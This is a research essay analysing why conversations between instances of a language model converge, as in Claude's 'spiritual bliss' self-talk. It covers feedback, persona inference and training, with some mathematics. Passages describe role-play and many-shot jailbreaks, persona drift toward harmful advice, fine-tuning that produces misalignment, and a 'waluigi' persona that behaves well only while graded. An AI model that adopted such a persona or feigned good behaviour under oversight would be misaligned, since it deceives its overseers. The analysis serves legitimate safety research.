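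The single-instance condition supports the feedback view. An instance with nobody to talk to still moved away from its starting point at first and then slowed down, as the groups did, so the pattern does not require two speakers who keep agreeing with each other. Kong and colleagues' steering experiment also supports the feedback view. They altered the internal activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which cut a measure of its sycophancy by 58%, but the conversations stayed just as narrow.

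Two results are harder to explain by simple feedback. The first comes from a decoder that penalised similarity to recent messages. At every step, it compared the 5 to 15 most likely tokens with up to six recent utterances and marked down tokens that would bring the new message closer to those utterances. If recent text were pulling each message towards itself, this penalty should have made the conversation range more widely. Instead, the average distance from the start was 0.110, compared with 0.144 under standard decoding (a difference that could be chance), and the distance between runs halved. The decoder also replaced random sampling with a fixed choice of the best-scoring token, so this is not a clean test.

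In the other result, removing long-term memory from GPT-4-mini made separate runs more alike, even though each run had less history to draw on. This fits the linear model if every message also includes some random variation. Stronger feedback makes the effects of that variation last longer, so separate conversations spread further apart, about twice as far at $a=0.9$ as at $a=0.5$. With weaker feedback, they all stay near the same default. The experiment reduced the feedback but did not remove it, because the recent conversation was still in place.

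This reasoning complicates the feedback view, because Kong and colleagues count the similarity between separate runs as part of the collapse, but feedback on its own tends to drive runs apart. The similarity must come from something the runs share, such as the model's training or the prompt. The runs still differed somewhat. When the researchers clustered blocks of text, the clusters matched which run a block came from much better than how late in the run it occurred.

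A compression test gives the best evidence that a run's own history matters. The program gzip shortens a text by replacing strings that have already occurred. Kong and colleagues found that late blocks of a run compressed better when gzip was given earlier text from the same run than when it was given text from another run of the same model, and that this advantage grew over time. The model's general style cannot explain the difference, because both runs share it. But gzip matches strings, so the test shows feedback in wording, which is not in dispute, and would miss a mood that carried over in new words.

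The unrelated passages are a weak test of whether a conversation returns after a disturbance. Each passage shifted the conversation, which then drifted back. But the passages were added only to the current prompt and not to the stored memory, so most of the disturbance disappeared by itself.

Some of the interventions may still work, since even large effects can fail to reach significance with three runs per condition. A strict instruction not to repeat earlier topics raised GPT-4-mini's average distance from the start by 0.09, from a baseline of about 0.12. The AutoGen framework raised Phi-4's by 0.20, from a baseline of about 0.17. Neither increase was significant after correction for the number of comparisons, but both are large enough to justify a larger experiment.

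### More randomness, less meaning?

When the temperature rose from 0 to 2, Phi-4's vocabulary grew 36-fold, while its average distance from the start fell from 0.15 to 0.02 and the distance between its runs fell from 0.45 to 0.02. GPT-4-mini's vocabulary grew 21-fold, while the same two distances fell from 0.11 to 0.03 and from 0.27 to 0.04. These results are easy to misread as evidence that random word choice strengthens the attractor.

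The text at temperature 2 was largely gibberish. A sample from Phi-4's second round strung together names, scraps of code and broken words, and GPT-4-mini mixed several scripts in one sentence. Blocks of gibberish probably have similar embeddings, so these tiny distances are weak evidence of shared themes. Kong and colleagues decline to conclude that a higher temperature generally reduces diversity of meaning.

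No temperature between 0 and 1.2 reliably moved runs further from their starting point than the standard 0.9 did, although intermediate temperatures generally allowed the most movement. In Phi-4 and GPT-4-mini, raising the temperature to 1.2 made separate runs markedly more alike. Farid's small models had stopped producing exact repetition loops by 0.9. This suggests that the narrowing does not depend on such loops, although Kong and colleagues tested different, larger models.

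At temperature 0, Phi-4's runs differed more from each other than at the standard setting, even though the sampler added no randomness. The runs began with different names for the instances, and those names were part of the context. Apparently, a change as small as a name can alter the course of a conversation, and later messages then preserve or enlarge the difference. This is better evidence of feedback than the similarity between runs, because it shows that early text affects much later text.

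### Induction heads in the transcripts

To look for a mechanism, Kong and colleagues fed finished transcripts through Llama-3-8B-Instruct and recorded its attention and its scores for the next token. They had already identified the model's induction heads with a separate test on repeated random tokens. In the transcripts, they looked for repeated tokens that had earlier appeared with more than one continuation, one of which was dominant. For instance, if "quiet" had usually been followed by "harbor" but sometimes by "room", they compared the scores for those two words when "quiet" came up again.

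Across 759 such events, the dominant continuation outscored the alternatives by 3.92 on average, a gap that makes one token about 50 times as likely as another at temperature 1. The dominant continuation was the model's top choice in 61% of events. The four strongest induction heads gave 21% of their attention to its earlier occurrences and 13% to those of the alternatives. In stretches of transcript where this difference in attention was larger, the difference in scores also tended to be larger, with a correlation of 0.62.

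This evidence is correlational, because Kong and colleagues did not report disabling any heads. The gap of 3.92 is for the whole model, not just the heads. Some of it probably doesn't come from the transcript, because phrases that dominate a conversation are often common in English, and Llama would favor them even if they hadn't appeared earlier. Scoring the same continuations with the earlier occurrences removed would show how much of the gap comes from copying.

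Another measurement has a similar weakness. Kong and colleagues tracked the most and least frequent words from the opening rounds. After 200 rounds, 92% of the frequent words were still in use, compared with 17% of the rare ones. They interpret this as a gradual loss of unlikely vocabulary. But rare words would be missing more often even if their frequencies never changed, so the gap alone is not evidence of feedback.

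### Meaning that repeats before words do

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) found that when reasoning models fall into loops, the meaning starts repeating before the words do. If copied words caused the meaning to repeat, the words should start repeating first. The team assembled 700 problems that tend to trap such models, including long square roots and logical paradoxes. Some of the resulting loops repeated digits, and others whole sentences.

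To study loops made of sentences, Duan and colleagues averaged the model's internal representation over each sentence and grouped the sentences into 200 clusters. In a trace from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the sequence of clusters began to cycle well before any text repeated. The sentences in that stretch were worded differently but kept returning to similar content. Duan and colleagues describe the model as trapped in a "semantic attractor".

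They also built an alarm that monitors these internal representations for signs of a coming loop. In eight models, it went off before 64% to 76% of the sentence loops, on average about 37 to 51 sentences ahead. It also went off in 24% to 34% of the responses that never looped. Some of these were presumably errors, but in others the model may have repeated itself for a while and then stopped.

This order of events is evidence against the idea that copying tokens causes themes to repeat. It fits a different version of the feedback view, in which ideas reinforce ideas directly and the wording follows. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* describes separate heads for copying tokens and copying concepts, which would make this possible. However, an averaged representation reflects wording as well as meaning, so a run of sentences that all begin with "But" or "Wait" might fall into the same clusters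 partly because of their shared wording.

These loops could also arise without feedback. Duan and colleagues found that they often followed an impasse, with remarks such as "I think I cannot solve it. But maybe I can try". A model that cannot solve a problem may return to the same few ideas because it has no others, just as the model in the maze task kept the same second choice without ever acting on it. Deleting the failed attempts from the context would help to distinguish this explanation from feedback. If the model still came up with the same ideas, its earlier attempts were not causing the repetition.

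Training affects how often models fall into sentence loops. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, did so on 45% of the problems, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model of the same size, did so on less than 1%. Both feed their output back in as input in the same way, and their rates for loops of digits were similar, at 17% and 19%. Reasoning models write much longer answers, which gives them more opportunity to loop, but they have also learned to produce long passages of self-questioning, and the sentence loops consist largely of such passages.

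### Why this bias and not another

A reader on Astral Codex Ten, the blog where Alexander published his essay, objected that Claude must have countless slight biases and asked why it would keep gravitating to this one. The linear model partly answers this if each trait has its own feedback as well as its own bias. A trait with a bias of 0.1 and feedback of 0.5 ends at 0.2, while one with a bias of only 0.02 but feedback of 0.98 ends at 1.0. So the trait that comes to dominate need not be the one with the largest bias. Talk of bliss may dominate because it prompts more of the same than talk of many other topics does.

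That is only a guess until someone measures the feedback for different traits. Measuring only the endpoints is not enough, because a large bias with no feedback can produce the same endpoint as a small bias with a lot of feedback. The early messages would differ, since a large bias without feedback appears at full strength immediately.

Another comment on Astral Codex Ten suggested that the direction comes from the situation. It argued that two AI assistants have little to talk about except being AI assistants, which leads them to consciousness and then to spirituality. The commenter guessed that the pattern would not appear in other contexts. If so, $b$ is not a fixed property of the model, and a different setting should produce a different endpoint.

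Alexander attributes the direction of the drift to the character that Claude is simulating. Anthropic presumably trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate, open-minded and curious, and he thinks the model responded by simulating a character with those traits, whom he calls "kind of a hippie". On his account, the interest in consciousness comes with that character, and feedback determines only how far the drift goes.

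## The case that the model infers a character from its context

Alexander's account of the bliss spiral depends on Claude simulating a character. The inference explanation applies the same idea to every text that a language model continues. Training data comes from many kinds of writer, and a model can predict the next word better if it infers from the text so far what kind of writer produced it. A wistful message is evidence of a wistful writer, so it makes another wistful message more likely even if the two share no words.

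Within a single conversation, inferring a character from context looks just like feedback. But if the inference is exact, it leads to a different prediction about where conversations end up on average.

### From hidden concepts to characters

Part of the idea comes from research on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Xie and colleagues (2021) explained this as Bayesian inference: training teaches the model many hidden concepts, and the prompt makes some of them more probable than others. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, write this for a context $x$, an output $y$ and a concept $c$ as

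$$p(y\mid x)=\int_c p(y\mid c)\,p(c\mid x),\qquad p(c\mid x)\propto p(x\mid c)\,p(c)$$

The prediction is an average over concepts. Each concept's weight depends on its prior probability $p(c)$, which comes from training, and on how well it predicts the context, $p(x\mid c)$.

A concept can be a character as well as a task such as translation. Andreas (2022) argued that predicting a text well requires a model of the agent who wrote it. That same year, the pseudonymous writer janus published the essay "Simulators", which distinguishes the model from the characters it simulates. Shanahan and colleagues (2023) proposed role play as a way to understand chatbots.

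Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, credit these writers and apply the idea to today's assistants. According to the persona selection model, pre-training on a huge body of text gives a model a distribution over personas. Post-training, the stage in which developers turn the model into an assistant, then updates that distribution. Each training example raises the weight of personas that would have given its response and lowers the weight of the others. The result is a distribution over versions of one character, the Assistant, and the conversation so far narrows it further. A prompt with many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests can make a model comply too. In Marks and colleagues' account, this happens because the examples are overwhelming evidence that the Assistant complies with everything.

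For proponents of this view, the most useful evidence for separating inference from copying comes from fine-tuning. Models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary coding requests also begin to express a desire to harm people. This does not happen when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, although the code is essentially the same. Insecure code that nobody asked for suggests a malicious or careless writer, while the same code on request suggests only someone who follows instructions. This comparison comes close to separating the two explanations, because the amount of text stays the same and only what it reveals about the writer changes. However, the evidence concerns training, and inference from a conversation could work differently.

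In a summary of Anthropic's *persona selection model*, the researchers say they are confident that it is an important part of how current assistants behave, but less confident that it is a complete explanation.

### How quickly examples change a persona

Bigelow and colleagues tested whether evidence in a conversation changes a model's persona as Bayes' rule implies. They used five sets of 1,000 questions, with each set about one trait, such as psychopathy, narcissism or the belief that life has no meaning. Each question gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a statement and asked whether it would say something like that. Before the question, they placed up to 128 others in the context, with answers that fit the trait.

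The fitting answer was "Yes" for half the statements and "No" for the other half. A model that simply copied the most common earlier answer would therefore match the persona only about half the time. Instead, the probability of a fitting answer rose slowly at first, then steeply, and levelled off near 100%. If $p$ is this probability and $N$ the number of examples, the curve follows

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

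Here $b$ is the leaning before any examples, $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence, and $\alpha$ is a discount on later examples. The fitted values imply that later examples count for less, whereas all examples would count equally if $\alpha$ were 0. With the made-up values $b=-4$, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the persona has a probability of 12% after 4 examples, 50% after 16 and 88% after 36.

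Bigelow and colleagues also steered the model by adding a vector for the trait to its internal activations. Within a moderate range, this added a constant to the right-hand side, as a change in the prior would. In the made-up case, a steering vector that adds 1 would move the halfway point from 16 examples to 9. The combined formula predicted the model's probabilities at steering strengths it had not been fitted to, with a correlation of 0.98, and predicted the halfway point almost as well. So a small change in a model's initial leaning can greatly change how much text it takes to alter the persona.

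Feedback between messages would require this kind of dose-response curve, and copying single words can't easily explain it. Attention heads that copy concepts might explain it, by finding earlier statements with a similar meaning and reusing their answers. The same formula also fitted a task with no character in it, in which the model had to learn scrambled labels for financial news. The curve is therefore good evidence that the effects of examples accumulate, but weaker evidence that the model is inferring a character from them.

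### What a model learns from its own text

In those experiments, the researchers chose evidence that all supported the same conclusion. A model that reads its own output gets mixed evidence, which in the ideal case balances exactly.

Suppose a model is an exact Bayesian mixture of personas. Let $w_k$ be the weight of persona $k$, meaning the probability that $k$ is the speaker given the text so far, and let $P_k(x)$ be the probability that $k$ would write $x$ next. The model's prediction is

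$$P(x)=\sum_k w_k P_k(x)$$

After $x$ joins the context, Bayes' rule gives the new weight:

$$w_k'=\frac{w_k P_k(x)}{P(x)}$$

If the model samples from its own predictions at temperature 1, each $x$ comes up with probability $P(x)$. The average new weight is then

$$E[w_k']=\sum_x P(x)\,\frac{w_k P_k(x)}{P(x)}=w_k\sum_x P_k(x)=w_k$$

The $P(x)$ cancels, and the last sum equals 1 because it adds up the probabilities of everything persona $k$ could write. The expected weight of every persona therefore does not change. The same argument applies to every later token. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

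Suppose persona A is a poetic speaker with weight 0.9 and persona B is a plain one with weight 0.1. In each message, A mentions the stars with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. The model mentions them with probability $0.9\times0.6+0.1\times0.4=0.58$. If it does, the weight of A rises to $0.54/0.58=0.931$. If it does not, which happens with probability 0.42, the weight of A falls to $0.36/0.42=0.857$. The average weight of A after the message is $0.58\times0.931+0.42\times0.857=0.9$, the same as before.

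As evidence builds up, the weight of A approaches 1 in some conversations and 0 in the rest. The average stays at 0.9, so 90% of conversations must go to A. Self-generated text can therefore lock in a persona, but only with a probability equal to that persona's current weight. Sampling message by message from the mixture is equivalent to picking a persona at the start, by weight, and generating the whole conversation from it. As the conversation gets longer, the text provides more evidence of which persona was picked.

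By the same reasoning, a rare persona that starts with a weight of 0.01 can reach 0.5 in at most 2% of conversations, because a larger share would push its average weight above 0.01.

Persona inference can be distinguished from amplification only across many conversations. Within a single conversation, both make further mentions of stars more likely after the first ones, and both let the poetic voice become established. In the linear model of feedback, strong feedback makes the average message ten times as spiritual by the end, whereas in an exact mixture where each persona keeps its habits, the thirtieth message is on average no more spiritual than the first. If a rapturous persona had a weight of 5% at the start, 5% of conversations should end in rapture, so exact inference would not turn a slight initial tendency into the usual outcome.

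One important exception is a persona whose habits change over time, as when a reserved speaker grows more intimate with a friend. A model could give such a character a high weight from the start, and the conversation would become rapturous without any change in the weights on different characters. To rule this out, researchers would need to know the model's predictions for the later course of a conversation as well as for its next message.

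### Do bad characters absorb good ones?

In March 2023, Cleo Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* used persona inference to argue that chatbots tend to turn bad. Waluigi is the villainous counterpart of Luigi, a Nintendo hero. Nardo first claims that training a model to have a desirable property makes the opposite easier to bring out. Nardo reasons that rules usually appear where people break them, that stories pair heroes with villains, and that once a model can represent a complicated character, reversing a few of its traits takes little extra information. For instance, a prompt in which Bob declares his hatred of croissants fits a man who hates them, but it also fits a man who secretly loves them and lives under a tyranny that controls what people eat for breakfast.

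The second claim is that these bad characters are attractors. A polite chatbot could be a truly polite character (a luigi) or a rude one that is pretending (a waluigi). A rude message rules out the luigi, but a polite message is consistent with both, because the waluigi pretends to be polite. Nardo concluded that a long enough conversation will end with the waluigi. As evidence, Nardo cited published conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned hostile and did not turn friendly again.

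If the model is an exact mixture that samples its own predictions, the conclusion contradicts the constant average. A reply to the post shows the mistake with a small example. In it, luigi is always polite, waluigi is polite half the time, and each starts with a weight of 50%. Each polite message doubles the odds in favor of luigi.

| Messages | Weight of luigi if all were polite | Conversations with a rude message so far |
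|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 97% | 48% |
| 10 | 99.9% | just under 50% |

The share of conversations that turn rude approaches 50%, the initial weight of waluigi, and never exceeds it. Nardo is right that the evidence is lopsided, because a rude message rules out luigi at once, while each polite message raises luigi's weight only a little. But polite messages are more common, and the two effects cancel exactly on average.

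Other replies defended the conclusion by pointing to limited memory. If only the last ten messages fit in the model's context, the weight of waluigi never falls below 1 in 1,025, however long the conversation has been polite. If waluigi also stays rude after revealing itself, a rude message eventually appears and the model continues as waluigi from then on.

The wait could be very long, though. With a window of ten polite messages, the chance that the next message is rude is 1 in 2,050, and with a window of twenty it is about 1 in two million. If waluigi is rude less often, each polite message is weaker evidence against it, which can shorten the wait. For example, if it is rude only once in a hundred messages, it still has a weight of 27% after a window of 100 polite messages, and the chance of a rude message is about 1 in 370. The argument from memory is therefore sound, but how much it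 matters depends on how often the bad character is rude.

Nardo later accepted that the change is not inevitable, because a conversation can also get stuck in other states, such as repeating one word forever. A reply, *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, disputes part of the first claim. It argues that training for a desirable property should not make the opposite easier to bring out if the property is simple and both it and its opposite are already common in the training data.

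Nardo also argued that reinforcement learning from human feedback cannot remove a waluigi that behaves well whenever people are grading it. This is correct in a Bayesian mixture, because behavior that both characters would produce cannot change the odds between them. But such behavior also cannot make the waluigi more likely relative to the luigi. One commenter objected similarly, asking how training could strengthen a bad character that never shows itself.

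### When the average can move

The constant average depends on exact inference, and there is evidence that language models depart from it. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a closely related property on data whose order does not matter. They give the example of a drug trial with results for 50 of its 100 patients. A model could predict the outcome for the last patient directly, or it could first make up results for the others and then predict. For a Bayesian model the two predictions agree on average, because invented patients contain no new information. For outcomes $Z_1, Z_2, \dots$ and any number of steps $k$, the condition is

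$$p(Z_{n+1}=z\mid Z_{1:n})=p(Z_{n+k}=z\mid Z_{1:n})$$

Falck and colleagues tested models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in three experiments with simple artificial data. The condition held when the models generated short sequences, but their predictions drifted on longer ones. The researchers call this "introspective hallucination", since the model changes its predictions by querying itself.

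The later paper *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) instead reports drift near the beginning of the sequence as a model samples its own answers, and a tuning method that greatly reduces it. The two studies used different tasks and models, so their results need not conflict. Neither study measured personas, and a conversation differs greatly from a list of patients because the order of its messages matters. The results make drift in personas plausible but do not indicate which persona would gain.

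Even the direction of an error is hard to guess. If the model in the stars example counted each message as twice the evidence it is, the weight of A would move to 0.953 or 0.8 and average 0.889, so the rarer persona would gain. If it counted each message as half the evidence, the average would rise slightly, to 0.901. Overreacting to evidence makes the weight vary more between conversations, but in this example it does not favor the persona that started with more weight.

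One possible source of error is how a model tracks word order. A calculation in *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) shows how position information can make predictions depend on the order of past outcomes when only their counts should matter. In that simplified setting, the upper limit on the effect shrinks roughly with the square root of the text's length, so error from this source would matter less as a conversation grew. More generally, *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) notes that models can learn to predict as a Bayesian would in controlled settings, but that this depends on how they were trained.

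The result may also fail after post-training. If post-training only changes the weights of personas, as the persona selection model implies, the average stays constant at the new weights. But post-training also rewards responses that people or other models rate highly. A model that has learned to produce such responses may no longer be predicting what any mixture of speakers would say, in which case the derivation does not apply. The result also depends on the sampler, because at any temperature other than 1 the tokens no longer come from the distribution that the weights describe.

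The most obvious exception is a conversation with someone else, whose messages do not come from the model's own predictions. In the stars example, six messages in a row without stars would cut the weight of A from 0.9 to 0.44. If the model wrote those messages itself, other conversations in which the weight rose would balance the drop, but a user who never mentions stars lowers the weight in every conversation.

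Self-talk is a less obvious case. Two instances of one model have the same weights, but each normally sees the other's messages as a user's. A model trained on conversations with people would predict that a user writes like a person, perhaps with short questions and changes of subject. Another assistant's long, appreciative replies would be unlikely under that prediction, and each instance might treat them as evidence of an unusual kind of conversation. If so, the average can drift even when both instances infer perfectly. Having one instance write both sides as a continuous script, at temperature 1, would come closer to the conditions of the derivation. If that script converged much less than ordinary self-talk, the partner's messages would be an important part of the explanation.

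### Drift along the Assistant Axis

The fullest study of how another speaker affects a persona is *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, January 2026). The researchers had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, each play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, while answering 240 questions under several instructions. For each role, they averaged the model's internal activations over the responses that fitted the role, which gave a role vector. They then subtracted the average of the role vectors from the model's activations when it answered as itself. The difference is a direction inside the model that they call the Assistant Axis, with the usual assistant at one end and characters such as bards and ghosts towards the other.

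When the researchers pushed the models' activations along this axis, away from the assistant end, the models became more willing to take on other identities, and a strong push often produced mystical or theatrical prose. In models without post-training, a push towards the assistant end produced more descriptions of helpful human roles, such as therapist and consultant, and fewer of spiritual or religious purposes. So at least part of the contrast between assistants and mystics comes from pre-training. The study did not include Claude or self-talk, so any connection to the bliss spiral is speculative.

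To observe drift, Lu and colleagues had a more advanced model play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations in each of four areas and repeated the experiment with three different models as the user. In coding and writing help, the tested models stayed within the assistant's usual range. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, they drifted much further towards the other end. This happened in all three tested models, whichever model played the user.

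The kinds of message that preceded the drift fit the inference explanation. The model moved far from the assistant end of the axis after emotional disclosures, demands that it describe its experience, and requests for a particular authorial voice. It stayed near the assistant end after technical questions and clearly limited tasks. People confess loneliness to friends, so a model that infers its role from the conversation would reply more like a friend. However, the model's position on the axis may partly reflect the subject of the conversation. The dimensions that separate personas account for only 19% to 34% of the variation in the models' activations during ordinary chats, and content and wording probably account for some of the rest. A tender reply to a grieving person could therefore lie further from the assistant end without any change of character.

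Lu and colleagues then asked whether a response's position depends more on the latest user message or on the conversation's earlier position. They used embeddings of 15,000 user messages to predict the position of the next response. The embeddings explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous response. They concluded that position depends mainly on the latest message rather than the earlier position, although they note that the message also depends on the conversation.

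The test does not support this conclusion very well, because it never included the earlier position as a predictor. The messages in a therapy conversation are all about therapy, so almost any of them would predict roughly where the responses lie, even if the latest message had no special influence. The weak result for movement is also ambiguous. The latest message alone might predict movement poorly if each message fully determined the position of the response, because movement would then depend on the difference between two successive messages. It would also predict movement poorly if the persona mostly stayed where it was and shifted at random.

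A regression that included both the latest message and the earlier position would be better. Sending the same message to a fresh conversation and to one that had already drifted would be better still. If the two responses had the same position, the history would not matter much.

Two other results from the study suggest that history does matter. In one experiment, the model first answered an unrelated question in an assigned role and then received a harmful request. The further the first answer was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The instruction to play the role was still in the context, though, so this does not show that the model's own first answer had an effect. The particular role also mattered, since demons gave more harmful answers than angels even though both lay about equally far from the assistant.

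The other result comes from a single conversation in which the user told Qwen to act as a broker of insider-trading information. The model's position dropped sharply, and it gave unethical advice. The user then asked for practical explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and after enough of these the model returned to the assistant's range. When the user next asked about getting a fake passport, it refused in half of the repeated samples, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical requests. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign of an "Assistant attractor". The return took several messages, which suggests that the model's character does not depend only on the latest one. The model also went from a bad character to a good one, contrary to the strong version of the Waluigi argument. But the user's questions caused the return, so it is not evidence that the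 model would have gone back by itself.

Finally, Lu and colleagues tried to prevent drift with a method called activation capping. If $h$ is the activation at some layer, $v$ the direction of the axis and $\tau$ a minimum position, they replace $h$ with

$$h-v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\,0)$$

Capping leaves the position $\langle h,v\rangle$ unchanged when it is above the minimum and raises it to the minimum when it falls below. Capping several layers at once cut harmful responses to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with almost no loss on tests of ability. The researchers also replayed the user messages from conversations in which uncapped models had encouraged delusions or suicidal thoughts, and the capped models no longer did so.

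This is good evidence that the internal change contributes to the harmful behavior, but it does not show whether the model's own earlier replies drive the drift. Capping was active from the first message, so it altered those replies as well as the current one. Researchers could instead let a conversation drift, rewrite only the model's earlier replies in the assistant's usual voice, and continue without capping. If the model stayed near the assistant end despite the same emotional messages from the user, its earlier replies must have been sustaining the drift.

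## The case that training fixes where conversations end up

In the conversations that Lu and colleagues studied, how far a model drifted from its assistant persona depended heavily on the user's subject. When a model talks to itself, no user brings in a subject, so the conversation's direction has to come from the opening prompt, chance or the model's weights. According to the training explanation, it comes mostly from the weights, and the model falls back on trained habits as the influence of the opening fades.

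In a strong version of this view, feedback plays no part, so the model would write much the same late messages even if someone had replaced its earlier ones. In a moderate version, training determines where the conversation ends up, and feedback is only how it gets there. Both versions predict that independent conversations between copies of one model end up in the same place. Feedback alone would produce a different result, as an old model from probability theory shows.

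### Reinforcement in an urn

A Pólya urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another ball of the same color, and repeats this many times. Every red draw makes the next red draw more likely, just as every copy of a sentence makes the next copy more likely. The share of red balls eventually settles, but at a different value in each urn, and all values are equally likely.

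To see why, take $n$ draws of which $k$ are red. The urn holds 2 balls before the first draw, 3 before the second and $n+1$ before the last, so the probability of any particular sequence has $(n+1)!$ in the denominator. The red draws contribute $1\times2\times\dots\times k$ to the numerator and the blue draws $1\times2\times\dots\times(n-k)$, whatever order they come in. Multiplying by the number of possible orders gives

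$$P(k\text{ red})=\frac{n!}{k!\,(n-k)!}\cdot\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!}=\frac{1}{n+1}$$

After 100 draws, no reds at all is exactly as likely as 50 reds. Pure reinforcement preserves early accidents, so separate urns disagree.

An urn that starts with 90 red balls and 10 blue ones behaves differently, because one more ball hardly changes the odds. If an urn starts with $r$ red balls and $b$ blue ones, the final share of red has mean $r/(r+b)$ and standard deviation

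$$\sqrt{\frac{rb}{(r+b)^2(r+b+1)}}$$

| Starting balls | Balls added per draw | Mean final share of red | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 red, 1 blue | 1 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| 9 red, 1 blue | 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 90 red, 10 blue | 1 | 0.9 | 0.03 |
| 90 red, 10 blue | 100 | 0.9 | 0.21 |

The last row uses the same formula with $r=0.9$ and $b=0.1$, since only the ratio of starting balls to balls added each time matters. If the starting balls stand for the training prior and the added balls for text in the context, close agreement between runs means the prior is strong compared with the feedback.

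In this urn the average share stays constant, as the persona weights do under exact inference, but some feedback is stronger. Suppose the chance of drawing a color is proportional to the square of its number of balls. With 90 red balls and 10 of the other color, the first draw is red 98.8% of the time, and almost every urn ends up nearly all red. The urns still end up alike, but with a more extreme share than they started with. So similar outcomes rule out feedback that works alone from a neutral start, but not feedback that amplifies a modest bias.

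### Two hundred conversations about consciousness

The best-known case of agreement is the "spiritual bliss" pattern in Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic described in the model's system card. The researchers connected two instances and gave them a minimal prompt such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the instances soon turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then moved to profuse gratitude, and by turn 30 most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or messages made of blank space.

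The figure of 90% to 100% applies only to the talk of consciousness. Ko and Geiping apply it to the whole progression in their summary, but Anthropic gives no number for the spiritual ending, only "most".

In 200 conversations of 30 turns each, "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in all but one. A spiral emoji appeared in only 16.5% of the transcripts, but one of them contained 2,725 spirals, about nine-tenths of the total across all 200. That conversation, at least, must have come very close to a repetition loop.

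Jake Eaton, interviewing the Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish in *Claude Finds God*, described the pattern as "some sort of feedback loop". The pattern may well build up that way, but the similarity between conversations also suggests a cause in the weights or the prompt.

Comparing how the conversations begin and end helps show whether feedback is also at work. The instances open by politely asking each other what they would like to discuss, and they end with "Namaste" and silence. When Anthropic let them leave at any time, they typically left after about seven turns, having discussed consciousness and gratitude but not bliss. Nothing in the setup changes between turn 7 and turn 30 except the text in the context, so the late messages must depend on that text somehow. This is a problem for the strong version of the training explanation. That version could still hold if training had taught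 Claude a script in which warm conversations grow steadily warmer, but Claude would still have to use the context to tell how far along the script it was.

The pattern also appeared in automated tests in which an auditor gave Claude specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful. About 13% of these conversations reached the bliss state within 50 turns. One began with a plan for darknet nodes and cryptocurrency mixing and ended with the words "The gateless gate stands open". The opening seems unlikely to have suggested that ending, so the case supports an origin in training. On the other hand, with the same weights but a different purpose and partner, the rate fell from "most" to 13%, even though the conversations could run longer.

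### Where later Claude models end

*Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an unofficial summary of part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes repeating the measurement on seven models. Each model held 200 conversations of 30 turns, with an open-ended instruction phrased in various ways. The table gives the reported endings for five of the models.

| Model | Ending | Share of conversations |
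|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Bliss | 32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Single emoji | about 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Single emoji | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Circular talk about being unable to stop | 55% |

The bliss ending disappears starting with the 4.5 generation. The most common topic also changes. In Sonnet 4 it is consciousness (about 72% of conversations), in Opus 4.6 it is whether the instances are merely performing (46%), and in Mythos Preview it is uncertainty (about 50%). In a typical Mythos Preview conversation, one instance asks for an unrehearsed reflection, the two may write a sonnet together, and then they try to say goodbye but keep discussing why they can't.

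This is probably the best evidence for the training explanation. All seven models received the same kind of instruction and read their own output, yet their conversations ended differently. The prompt cannot explain this, so the difference must come from the models. The comparison also shows that a later model's conversations need not end the way an earlier model's did, though it does not show which change in training removed the bliss.

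The disappearance may come partly from how conversations were labeled. In the repeat, "bliss" means affirmations in capitals, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, and exchanges that shrink to single emoji have their own category, whereas Anthropic's original description of bliss included emoji and silence. Similarly, consciousness is the main topic in only about 35% of Opus 4's conversations in the repeat, presumably because each conversation now counts under one dominant topic instead of every topic it touches.

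### Debates with a regular ending

The Claude models share a developer and much of their training, but Ko and Geiping's debates cover eight models from six developers, on topics including zoos, school uniforms and the death penalty. In each debate, two instances of the same model read the same neutral opening, and then one received arguments for a proposal and the other received arguments against it. Most debates ran for 20 turns, but Claude Opus 4.5's stopped at 10 to save money.

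To remove the effect of the topic, Ko and Geiping subtracted the average embedding for that topic from every message. They then scored how well each model's final messages stood apart from those of its nearest rival:

$$S=\frac{\text{mean squared distance between the model's endpoints and the rival's}}{\text{mean squared distance of the model's endpoints from their own center}}$$

The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron, a model from Nvidia, to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping take any score above 1 as a sign of separation, but the score can never be below 1. The scatter of a model's endpoints around their own center contributes to the top of the fraction as well as the bottom. If $W$ is that scatter and $D$ is the mean squared distance of the rival's endpoints from the same center, the formula reduces to

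$$S=\frac{W+D}{W}=1+\frac{D}{W}$$

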